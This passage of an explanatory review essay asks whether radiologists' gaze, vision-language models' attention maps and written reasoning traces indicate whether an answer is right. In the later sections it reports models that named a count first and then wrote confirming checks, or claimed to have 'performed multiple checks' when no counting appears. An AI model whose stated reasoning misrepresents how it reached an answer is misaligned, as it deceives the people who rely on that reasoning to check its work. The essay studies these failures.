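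Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski had more success in 1990 with a different kind of feedback. They gave radiologists a second look at chest X-rays and directed them back to where their eyes had lingered. Performance improved by 16%, according to Van De Luecht and Reed. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel report an improvement of 20% over a second look without feedback, so the extra viewing time alone can't explain the gain. The radiologists found more of the tumours and raised fewer false alarms, so they had not simply become more willing to report tumours.

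A coverage display shows viewers the areas they skipped, which an experienced reader usually skips for a good reason. A dwell display shows them the few places they looked at for a long time. The results of Manning and colleagues suggest that a missed nodule is more likely to be in those places. A dwell display also addresses the more common kind of miss on chest X-rays, in which the reader looks at a nodule but does not report it.

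Some of the benefit may come from how the display marks a region of interest. *Perceptual enhancement of pulmonary nodule recognition* discusses drawing a circle around the region, which shuts out distracting anatomy nearby and helps the eyes settle on the relevant features inside.

The successful studies also involved radiologists, while most of the people in the unsuccessful ones had no medical training. A 2024 study by Kok and colleagues compared both kinds of display among 78 medical students, who practised finding nodules on 16 X-rays. After each X-ray, a third of the students saw every area they had looked at for at least a tenth of a second, a third saw only the areas they had looked at for at least a second, and the rest saw no gaze display. In a later test without displays, the three groups scored 65%, 60% and 69%, so neither display seems to have helped them learn.

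The coverage display could add little, because in the final test the students' eyes missed only two nodules altogether. The dwell display addressed the right kind of error, but only four of the 26 students who saw it said they had used it to think about their decisions. Returning to a doubtful spot may help only readers who know enough to judge it better the second time. The test also differed from the one in 1990, in which radiologists received feedback on the images they were judging. Kok and colleagues measured whether students did better on new images after practising with feedback.

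### Recognising an expert and recognising an error

A reader's gaze can help show how experienced they are. In *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning*, Martinez, Ramirez-Tamayo and colleagues (2025) divided chest X-rays into squares and each reading into time periods, then counted how often the reader's eyes paused in each square during each period. They trained machine-learning programs on these counts to distinguish senior radiologists from trainees.

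The best programs reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0 with one senior radiologist and one trainee, but the best average fell to 0.82 with four of each. The first result is weak evidence about expertise, because a program could tell two people apart just by learning their personal habits.

Even a program that always recognised an expert would not show which of the expert's readings were wrong. In the first experiment by Kok and colleagues, the radiologists judged 91% of images correctly and the students 75%. Knowing that a reader was a radiologist would justify more confidence in all of that person's readings, including the 9% that were wrong. The radiologists typically had low coverage, but among readers with the same expertise, low coverage did not indicate a better reading.

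Coverage isn't a dependable sign of expertise either. In a review of 22 studies cited by Martinez and colleagues, two studies linked expertise to greater coverage and two linked it to less. Shorter viewing time was a more consistent sign, reported in ten of the studies.

Predicting whether a particular reading is wrong is harder, but gaze carries some information about it. Anikina, Ibragimova and colleagues, in *Longitudinal anatomical attention maps for recognizing diagnostic errors from radiologists' eye movements*, recorded the eye movements of four radiologists as each read 1,000 chest X-rays. A model trained on the images and the sequence of eye movements distinguished wrong readings from right ones with an AUROC of 0.79. A simpler model that used only gaze measurements reached 0.69.

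A model with an AUROC of 0.79 isn't accurate enough to settle whether a reading is right, but it could help a hospital choose which readings to check. The average of the model's success rates on right and wrong readings was about 74%. Suppose it correctly classifies 74% of each, and 20% of readings contain an error, the rate the same research group reports in *Prediction of Radiological Diagnostic Errors from Eye Tracking Data*. Out of 1,000 readings, the model would flag 148 of the 200 wrong ones and 208 of the 800 right ones. About 42% of the flagged readings would be wrong, compared with about 8% of the unflagged ones.

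The gaze patterns associated with errors looked careful. The odds of an error were more than twice as high when the reader's eyes paused an above-average number of times, or when they switched often between the two lungs. The odds were lower when the reader saw more new lung tissue with each pause.

The difficulty of the images could produce the same pattern. Some of the X-rays showed no disease and others showed three or more, and an image with several faint abnormalities would probably cause both more searching and more mistakes. Anikina and colleagues counted false alarms as errors too, so their model predicts wrong readings, not just missed findings. They tested it on new images but not on new radiologists. It may have learned how these four radiologists behave when they struggle, which might not apply to other radiologists.

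In *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis*, Awasthi, Le and colleagues (2024) aimed to identify the missed finding itself. Their system looks for abnormalities missing from the radiologist's report, then uses the gaze record to locate each one in the image. It recovered 71 of 93 missing findings and raised only nine false alerts.

However, Awasthi and colleagues created these misses artificially, by deleting or negating findings in finished reports. The gaze records therefore came from radiologists who had noticed and reported the abnormalities. A radiologist who overlooks an abnormality may look at it more briefly or not at all, which would give the system much less gaze data to use.

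It is also unclear how much gaze data helps a system find missed abnormalities. *Beyond the First Read* (2025) describes a system that compares a radiologist's annotations with the X-ray and uses no gaze data. It found 78% of simulated misses, close to the 76% found by Awasthi and colleagues' system, although only 44% of its alerts were correct. The two systems were tested differently, so these figures can't show which is better. A fair comparison would run one system with and without gaze data on abnormalities that radiologists had actually missed.

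## Do a model's attention maps show whether its answer is right?

An attention map resembles a record of a radiologist's gaze. Both mark the parts of an image that got the most attention, and both make an answer seem trustworthy when the marks fall in a sensible place. The comparison is loose, because a model takes in the whole image at once. But radiologists often look straight at a nodule and miss it, and models may do something similar. If the maps for wrong answers look as sensible as those for right answers, a sensible map is no reason to trust the answer.

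### The dispute of 2019

Researchers first argued about this in text-only models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of which words had mattered to a prediction, and that very different weights could often produce the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model's own weights can be meaningful even if other weights would also work, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation. They proposed stricter tests, and on one of them the learned weights did better than the substitutes. Xi, Tian and colleagues cite both papers in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) for the view that raw attention weights can be an unreliable guide to what a model relied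 on.

That dispute was about faithfulness, and settling it would not show whether attention maps predict correctness. If a model answers wrongly because it misread a road sign, an attention map that highlights the sign is faithful even though the answer is wrong.

### How focused is a map?

Mann and colleagues directly tested whether attention is linked to correctness in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three vision-language models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. The Attention–Confidence Assumption is their name for the common intuition that an answer should be trustworthy when attention is concentrated on the relevant region and unreliable when it is scattered. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a second account of the same tests. Both papers use two measures of focus.

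*Spatial entropy* measures how evenly attention spreads over the image:

H = −Σₛ mₛ log mₛ

Here mₛ is the share of the attention that falls on patch *s*. Entropy is 0 when one patch receives all the attention and log *n* when *n* patches share it equally. With natural logarithms, log *n* is about 1.4 for four patches, 4.6 for a hundred, and 6.4 for all 576 patches of an image in LLaVA-1.5.

Entropy doesn't depend on where the patches are, so four bright patches in a block score the same as four in the corners. The *cluster count* distinguishes the two. Mann and colleagues kept only the patches that made up the top 30% of the attention, counted the separate groups of touching patches, and subtracted one. A single block scores 0, and four bright corners score 3.

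They compared both measures with correctness on 3,090 questions. Of these, 1,000 asked whether an object was in the picture, 2,000 were about counting and spatial relations, and 90 were open-ended. The correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the cluster count (−0.034 to 0.036). Even the largest correlation in these intervals would be too small to be useful.

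A correlation this close to zero could still hide a relationship if focused attention accompanies right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others. Mann and colleagues found that in about 15% of a sample of LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers, attention formed a tight spot on the relevant object. In one of these, the model attended only to a chair and answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" In about 22% of right answers, attention was scattered, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?" No single spot in a picture shows that it is raining, so one would expect a scattered map for that question.

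Counting questions cause a similar problem. When shown three baseball players, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Four" and gave that word a probability of 92%, although its attention formed three spots. Three spots score as less focused than one on the cluster count, but a careful count of three players should produce three spots.

However, mixed question types can't be the whole explanation. Mann and colleagues also analysed each model separately on POPE, a benchmark that contains only yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. The attention measures had AUROCs between 0.501 and 0.505, no better than guessing.

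Accuracy also doesn't seem to peak at some intermediate level of focus, a pattern that a simple correlation would miss. Mann and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 features of the maps, including combinations that could capture such a peak. It correctly told right answers from wrong ones 52% to 55% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%.

Attention maps contain some information about correctness. Mann and colleagues trained a neural network on the complete maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 (18,432 numbers per answer), using answers already marked right or wrong. On new POPE questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.725. But people usually see attention as a heatmap, and nobody could pick out such a pattern from one by eye.

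### Why hiding the brightest patches still costs accuracy

Mann and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma lost 8 to 11 percentage points of accuracy without their most-attended patches. This is compatible with a correlation of zero because the two results measure different things. The hiding experiment compares a model's answers to the same questions with and without the patches, while the correlation compares answers to different questions with all the patches in place. Attention seems to gather material from the image, which the model may then interpret correctly or incorrectly.

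The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Mann and colleagues don't report a comparison with hiding the same number of patches at random, so part of the drop may come from losing 30% of the picture. They also give no figure for Qwen2-VL.

Xi and colleagues found that models can do without much of their attention. They replaced the attention scores in some layers and heads with random noise, where a head is one of the parallel sets of weights within a layer. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE rose from 86.5% to 87.5%. On VMC-Bench, which combines questions from 20 datasets, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 50.7%.

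But the choice of layers and heads mattered greatly, and Xi and colleagues made it by trial. When they put the noise in layers 2 to 7 of LLaVA-1.5, its accuracy on VMC-Bench fell to 36.3%. When they put it in every head of the chosen layers in LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 30.1%. These models do need attention, but someone who maps one layer and head may be looking at weights that make no difference to the answer.

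This result is compatible with the damage from hiding patches. Hiding a patch removes its content from every head at once, while noise in some heads leaves it available to the others.

Mann and colleagues attribute the failure of attention maps to predict correctness to what they call *symbolic detachment*. In LLaVA-1.5, attention to the image sharpens abruptly at layer 2 and then barely changes for about 28 layers. The model's internal representation of the image also changes little until the last few layers, where the model settles on its answer. The map therefore reflects a selection made much earlier, and the mistakes happen after that selection.

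The account fits LLaVA-1.5 but can't be the general explanation. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that PaliGemma does not show this pattern. Yet the focus of PaliGemma's attention predicts correctness no better than LLaVA-1.5's does.

### Better signals from the same models

Other signals from the same models did much better on POPE, as these AUROC figures from Mann and colleagues show:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
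|---|---|---|---|
| Focus of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Self-consistency | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Self-consistency is how often a model gives the same answer across repeated samples. Mann and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. The method takes about ten times as much computing as a single answer, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. It did help with the baseball players, where the answer often switched between "Four" and "Three" across samples, showing uncertainty that the 92% probability didn't reflect.

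A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that reads a property, here correctness, from the model's internal activations. Mann and colleagues trained theirs on 60% of the questions, chose the best layer using another 20%, and tested it on the rest. Comparing the probe with entropy and the cluster count is a little unfair, because those measures involved no training. A fairer comparison is with the neural network they trained on LLaVA-1.5's attention maps, which scored 0.725, well below the probe's 0.956.

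One of PaliGemma's mistakes shows how the two kinds of signal can disagree. The model was shown a picture of a dog on a surfboard and asked, "Is the dog wearing a collar?" It answered "No", but the dog was wearing a red collar. Its attention was concentrated in a single spot on the dog, with an entropy of 0.321, which put the map among the most focused 15%. Mann and colleagues translated the activations at each layer into a provisional answer and found that support for "Yes" grew over the first ten layers, but "No" was ahead by layer 14. The probe flagged the answer as unreliable.

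Mann and colleagues also compared probes with the probability the model assigned to its own answer, using one benchmark of everyday scenes and another that requires reading text in images. The probe did better in three of the six comparisons. On everyday scenes, Qwen2-VL's own probability reached 0.892, while the probe reached only 0.778. Anyone who wants to rely on a probe would therefore need to test it on the kind of question it will face.

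These results all come from three small models, released in 2023 and 2024, with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Current models are far more capable, and Mann and colleagues accept that attention may track correctness more closely in larger models. Outsiders can't check this in closed models because the test requires the attention weights. The results are strong evidence about these three models, but only a reason to be suspicious of attention maps from later ones.

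### The right region and the wrong answer

Entropy and the cluster count describe the shape of a map but not what lies under its bright spots. Most people who look at a heatmap want to know whether the model attended to the right thing.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used images on which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. In the early layers, the models attended mostly to the text of the question. Deeper layers gave relatively more attention to the image and concentrated it on small regions, which tended to lie inside the boxes even when the answer was wrong. In one case, a model attended to the right part of the picture but mentioned a "nano receiver" that was not there, probably because those words often appear near the brand name "Logitech" in text.

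Liu and colleagues then tested whether this attention was directed at anything useful. They darkened the parts of each image that received little attention and asked the question again. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models.

The largest gain was 11.1 points, in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but it is weak evidence that this model had found the relevant regions itself. For technical reasons, Liu and colleagues used the attention of a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, to choose which regions of its images to highlight. The four models that worked from their own family's attention gained 4.6 to 6.5 points, so highlighting the evidence reduced their errors by only 11% to 21%.

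How well a map shows where the evidence is also depends on which layers are used. Liu and colleagues measured this with a different kind of AUROC, the chance that a patch inside the box receives more attention than a patch outside it. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it was 0.57 when they averaged all the layers and 0.79 when they used the best layers and cleaned up the map. They needed about a hundred images with boxes to identify the best layers. A heatmap made without that step could miss evidence that the model attended to.

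*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered versions of familiar images, such as an Audi logo with a fifth circle and a chicken with a third leg. Five leading models of 2025 made no mistakes on the original images but gave the right answer for only 17% of the altered ones. About three-quarters of their answers on the altered images would have been right for the originals. When a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, counted the circles in the altered Audi logo, its attention in the final layer covered all five, but it answered "4". It made the same kind of mistake on altered flags and three-legged animals.

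These maps are chosen examples, so they don't show how often a model attends to the right place and still miscounts, but other results from Vo and colleagues support their interpretation. A simple classifier identified the number of legs from the output of the models' image encoders with 95% accuracy, so the information had entered the models and something later overrode it. Removing the background, which helps to identify the familiar object, raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. The pictures themselves were not confusing, since people who saw the altered animals for two seconds counted the legs correctly 94% of the time.

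In both studies, the likely cause of the errors is what the model learned from text. Liu and colleagues note that vision-language models usually combine a large language model with a much smaller image encoder, which may let expectations from language outweigh what is in the picture. A larger language model doesn't necessarily help. Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B was slightly less accurate on their altered images than the 7B version (13.9% against 16.6%).

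### Sorting answers by where the model looked

Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, sorted 100 answers by whether the answer was right and whether the model had relied on a region that made sense to a person. They made their heatmaps by blurring different parts of the image to find the region that mattered most to the answer, rather than by using attention weights. Blurring this region should make the model's answer much less probable, and restoring it to an otherwise blurred image should make the answer probable again. Such a map is better evidence of what a model relied on than its attention weights are, because it shows the effect of changing the image.

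The models gave both right and wrong answers when relying on sensible regions, and also when relying on odd ones. They tended to be right and to rely on sensible regions when questions were about the whole scene, but on questions about reasoning or spatial relations they were often wrong even when the region was sensible. LLaVA-OneVision relied on sensible regions more often than the other models on most types of question, but it was not always more accurate. Another model, Cambrian, did well at counting while often relying on regions that people found odd.

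A hundred answers are too few for precise percentages, and human intuition is an imperfect standard because a region that looks irrelevant to a person may contain something a model can use. Still, the errors on reasoning and spatial questions show that a map can highlight the right region when the answer is wrong, even if the map comes from a better method than attention weights.

Xing and colleagues also found answers for which any attention map would be uninformative. On MMVP, a benchmark of 300 questions about images that models find hard to tell apart, they blurred the whole image and measured how far the probability of LLaVA-1.5's original answer fell. For 25% of the questions, it fell by less than 30%. Like the models that answered "Mickey Mouse" after receiving a black crop, LLaVA-1.5 could produce much the same answer without seeing the evidence. A heatmap for such an answer would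 still have bright spots, because the method always highlights something. Xing and colleagues therefore excluded such questions before sorting the answers.

To see whether Mann and colleagues' results might hold in bigger models, it helps to look at Xing and colleagues' comparison of versions of the same model with language components of different sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in one family. Size did not significantly affect which regions the models relied on (p = .121), but the design of the vision component did (p = .0008). Scale alone may not change which regions a model relies on, but this result does not show whether relying on the right regions becomes a better sign of a right answer as models grow.

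### Does attention to the evidence predict more than focus does?

The best evidence for attention maps comes from Xi and colleagues. They treated the patches of an image as points in a network and linked two patches whenever the attention score between them was at least 0.1. Links involving regions relevant to the question made up 13.1% of all links for right answers and 4.2% for wrong ones.

This threefold difference suggests that the location of attention matters even if its sharpness doesn't. But group averages don't show how well the measure would sort individual answers. If every right answer had a share of 13.1% and every wrong one had 4.2%, the AUROC would be a perfect 1.0. If instead the share was 100% for 13.1% of the right answers and 4.2% of the wrong ones, and zero for all the others, the averages would be the same but the AUROC would be only 0.54.

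The size of the relevant object could also explain part of the difference. A bus that fills half the picture covers many patches, so it would tend to have a larger share of the links than a distant bicycle. The bus is also easier to recognise. Attention would then appear to predict correctness because both depended on the object's size.

This result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that models attend to the evidence even when they answer wrongly. They compared attention inside and outside the box, and attention can be higher inside than outside when the answer is wrong, and higher still when it is right. Attention to the evidence would then be necessary for a right answer but not enough to ensure one, so it would be useful mainly as a warning when it is missing.

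Even the warning would have exceptions. Cambrian could count correctly while relying on odd regions of the image, and LLaVA-1.5 could sometimes answer with almost no help from it. Some questions also have no relevant region to attend to, such as "Is there a chair?" when the room has none.

Attention to the evidence may therefore predict correctness better than focus does, but none of these studies measured both on the same answers. A proper test would use images on which people had marked the evidence. Researchers would calculate how much attention fell inside each marked area, correct for the area's size, and compare this measure's AUROC with entropy's. They would also need to compare questions of similar difficulty, because large, obvious objects could otherwise produce the result by themselves.

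Even if attention to the right evidence predicted correct answers, a person checking the map would need to know where the evidence is. The check saves work only when finding the evidence is easier than answering the question. Someone who can tell whether the map highlights the total on a receipt can also read the total. Checking the map might save work in counting a large flock of birds in a photograph, since the flock is easy to see but takes time to count. It would not help with a faint nodule on a chest X-ray, because finding the nodule is most of the task.

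Attention in tool selection has the same problem. When a language model chooses from a list of tools, its attention to the correct tool's description predicts its choice with an AUROC of 0.751. The AUROC is only 0.603 when researchers measure attention before the decision, so part of the stronger signal may reflect a choice the model has already made. In both cases, an observer has to know which tool is correct to calculate the score, and anyone who knows that can check the model's choice in the tool log instead.

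## Can a right answer come with a wrong derivation?

Someone looking at an attention map has to guess what the highlighted region contributed to the answer. A chain of thought seems to require less guessing, because a reader can check each statement. But few readers do so when the answer is right, because they assume the steps were sound. The pupil who reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes shows that this assumption can be wrong, but not how often it is wrong for language models.

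To find out, researchers must judge whether each step is valid, which is slow and open to dispute when the reasoning is in ordinary English. Puduppully and colleagues therefore used iGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. A program generates the problems and records how to solve each one, so another program can check a model's working step by step.

### A problem about manatees

In one iGSM problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the small intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

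The walruses are irrelevant. The solver needs two quantities that the problem doesn't mention. The number of organs per manatee is the ilea plus the salivary glands, and the number of organs per marsh is the number of manatees in it multiplied by the organs each one has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, which becomes 16.

| Letter | Quantity | Calculation | Depends on |
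|---|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | 18 | – |
| A | Manatees per marsh | 3 + w = 21 | w |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A = 21 | A |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q + w = 16 | Q, w |
| z | Organs per marsh | A × m = 14 | A, m |

The last column describes the problem's dependency graph, a record of which quantities each calculation needs. The checking program uses it to test a model's working in four ways. Every letter must be defined before it is used, each step must use exactly the quantities the graph lists for it, the arithmetic must be right, and the working must end with the quantity in the question.

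The check against the graph catches errors that leave every number unchanged, which a check of the sums would miss. Suppose a model calculates the organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w. This is wrong because A is the number of manatees in a marsh, so the model is adding a number of manatees to a number of ilea. But A and Q are both 21, so the model still gets 16 and goes on to the right answer of 14.

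### Harder problems and lucky errors

Puduppully and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, always with valid working that contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several levels of difficulty, up to 23 operations. Their main results come from one of these models:

| Operations | Answers right | Right answers with invalid traces | Valid traces with right answers | Invalid traces with right answers |
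|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 96.0% | 32% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 93.7% | 32% |

On familiar problems, right answers and valid traces almost always occurred together. On the hardest problems, 750 of the 2,376 right answers (32%) had invalid traces. Two more training runs, one of them twice as long, gave similar shares (32% and 29%).

As the problems got harder, going from 20 to 23 operations, the share of the model's traces that were invalid rose from 20% to 58%. About 32% of the invalid traces ended in a right answer at both levels, so a larger share of the model's right answers came from invalid traces on the harder problems.

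Of those 750 invalid traces, 384 passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only when compared with the problem. In nearly all of the 384, a step used the wrong quantity, but usually that quantity had the same value as the right one or gave the same result. One problem set the number of thalami in a stork at 7 more than the number of organs in an owl. The model used the number of cells in an owl instead, but both numbers were zero. In another 119 cases, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

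Errors can also cancel out. In a problem about national parks, the model calculated one number as 15 instead of 6. The problem then required adding 5 to this number, subtracting the same number and multiplying the result by 9, so the mistake did not affect the answer.

Such coincidences are more likely in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics, because there are only 23 possible values and about 15% of answers are zero. The 31.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models are right by luck elsewhere.

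Despite these lucky errors, validity predicted correctness well. At 23 operations, 68% of right answers had valid traces, compared with 6% of wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 11 and an AUROC of 0.81. A truly valid derivation from true premises can't end in a wrong answer. Some wrong answers still had traces marked valid, mainly because the program checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. At 20 operations, 124 of the 132 wrong answers with traces marked valid had a step that combined its quantities incorrectly.

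However, readers rarely have a dependency graph to check a trace against. They can more easily judge whether the working is well formed and the arithmetic is right, but a trace can pass both tests without being valid.

### Training on the wrong working

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on problems paired with the right answers but with traces taken from unrelated problems. One of these models was asked how many bones a shark has, given that the number equals another quantity whose value is 11. It wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, in which every quantity was zero, and then correctly answered "11".

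No trace from these models was valid, but they answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. Almost three-quarters of those problems needed seven operations or fewer. The models solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15. On harder problems, their accuracy fell to between 16% and 18%, about what they would have scored by always answering zero.

A model trained to give answers with no working scored 87.6%, which makes the 82% look less surprising. Short problems don't require written steps, so a model can solve them internally and write something irrelevant before the answer.

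Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the first 10%, 30% or 50% of the sentences in each training trace. Models trained on these traces wrote a scrambled block followed by ordinary steps, so none of their traces passed the checks.

| Working in the training data | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
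| First 30% scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| From unrelated problems | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Scrambling 10% of the sentences in the working barely changed accuracy, even though it affected 21% of the tokens because the researchers scrambled whole sentences. With 30% scrambled, the model was much less accurate, but still far more accurate than one with no working. An invalid trace can therefore help a model find the answer. The early steps are often simple enough for the model to do internally, and the readable steps that follow can still contain the later results.

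Working also looks careful when it contains only the steps the question needs. iGSM's creators had taken this as evidence that models plan their solutions. But the training traces contained no unnecessary steps either, so Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on working that calculated every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, 40% of its traces had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

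They also gave the original model problems with the same text but a question about a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of right answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of these steps led towards the quantity in the old question. The model had partly learned a habit of calculating towards the end of the chain. Still, most of its right answers had no unnecessary steps, so it usually adapted to the new question.

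Puduppully and colleagues caution against extrapolating from these models, which have only 124 million parameters, to frontier systems. They also point out that a model may still have done useful reasoning internally when its trace is invalid. In the shark problem, for example, the model could not have got 11 from its lines about canned peas, so it must have worked out the answer from the problem itself.

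### Mazes and employment records

The study built on earlier work with mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid after writing out a search by A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. The trace lists each cell that the search adds to its queue and each one it finishes with. A program can replay the list and reject a trace that, for example, enters a wall or doesn't produce the path the model gave.

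A model trained on 500,000 mazes found a correct path through 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of those correct paths had valid traces. In another experiment, the hardest mazes required longer searches than any in the training data. The model solved 16.2% of them, and 51.8% of its correct paths had valid traces.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace doesn't reliably predict a correct path, since some correct paths have invalid traces. This doesn't follow, because valid traces may still be much rarer among wrong paths than among correct ones, as they were among wrong answers to the school problems.

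A model trained on traces from unrelated mazes solved 83.3% of mazes, compared with 10.0% for a model trained without traces. Irrelevant text gave no such benefit on school mathematics problems. One possible reason for the maze result is that writing extra tokens lets a model do more computation, whatever the tokens mean. Puduppully and colleagues cite research in which meaningless filler helped with a task whose parts could be done in parallel, but did not replace working in which each step depends on the last. They suggest that harder school problems need more of this sequential work, while the unfamiliar mazes differed mainly in layout.

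Valmeekam and colleagues then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. In one model, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another, that share stayed at about 97% or 98%. So reinforcement learning can improve answers while traces become less valid, though this doesn't always happen. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that there is little reason to expect validity to improve when the reward doesn't depend on the trace's content.

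In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found similar mismatches in question answering. They trained small models to classify each question and pick out the relevant facts before answering. One question was where else Morus Hasratyan worked while employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A model trained on deliberately wrong traces produced a trace citing a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, followed by the correct answer, "History Museum of Armenia".

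Such mismatches also occurred in models trained on correct traces. One of them answered 94.4% of questions about short stories correctly but picked out the right facts only 24.7% of the time, so at least 69% of its answers were right even though it had picked out the wrong facts. Training on wrong traces did not consistently reduce accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B was more accurate after training on wrong traces than on correct ones for questions about dates (63.9% against 52.9%), but less accurate for questions from web searches (20.3% against 26.3%).

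### Right counts without any counting

The same separation occurs in much larger models. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models, including frontier models of 2026, to count a row of identical items. Each model whose limit they could measure counted reliably up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627.

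Dai and Fan tested 77 models with written reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning did not raise the typical model's limit (the median gain was zero), even though the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with it on. They attribute this to the items being identical, since a model can write "40 so far" but can't tie that count to a particular place in the row.

Dai and Fan then examined the reasoning behind 697 wrong answers. In 434 of them (62%), the visible reasoning did not lead to the number the model gave. Some models named a number first and then wrote checks that agreed with it. Others described a method without carrying it out. In 247 cases, the model counted items in its own copy of the row or in a list it was writing, and 125 of these counts stopped at a round number. One model counted to 1,000 and then wrote that it still had to count the actual row.

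A right answer could also lack a derivation. Dai and Fan found 80 right answers for rows longer than the model's usual limit, and 30 of these had no completed count. One frontier model stopped counting 198 items at 93, wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", and was right. Another gave the wrong number for a row of 37 items after writing that it had "performed multiple checks", although its trace contained no counting.

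These figures are approximate because a language model helped to classify the traces. Some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a model may have counted in its full reasoning even when the visible text shows no count. The 80 right answers are also unusual, since the models mostly failed at those lengths. But the traces gave little indication of the length at which models began to fail, since several models wrote the same kind of text below and above it.

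### Physics solutions and proofs by frontier models

Counting identical items is an artificial task that these models do badly. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined a task closer to real scientific work. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all frontier models at the time, to solve the same 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

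Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of these (16%) contained an error. Most of the errors did not undermine the argument. Eight were in abandoned lines of thought or steps the model later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra too small to change the answer.

Only two right answers lacked a valid supporting argument. One question asked whether one of a violin's resonance frequencies goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" on the grounds that the amplitude decreases, but the frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The other question required counting how many values of a certain kind lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of them were identical. They were about 11.79 and 11.85, so both were below 14 and the count was still right.

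About 1% of right answers here were lucky in this way, a far smaller share than in the hardest school problems. But the two rates measure different things. The small model's working consisted almost entirely of steps that led to the answer, so an error in it nearly always affected the derivation. The physics solutions also included explorations and asides, where an error might not affect the derivation.

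The count of 24 is also uncertain. The physicists and the language models agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24. The labelling also used the reference answers, which may have made errors easier to overlook when the answer was right.

Proofs give a stricter test because graders mark the argument itself. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges with experience of top-level mathematics competitions grade 5,062 proofs by six models. For some problems with a definite final answer, the judges graded only solutions that got the answer right. When the proof also had to be correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

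Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, so Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. Grading mistakes could account for much of Gemini's loss but not for o3's. A right answer is much stronger evidence of a sound proof for some models than for others.

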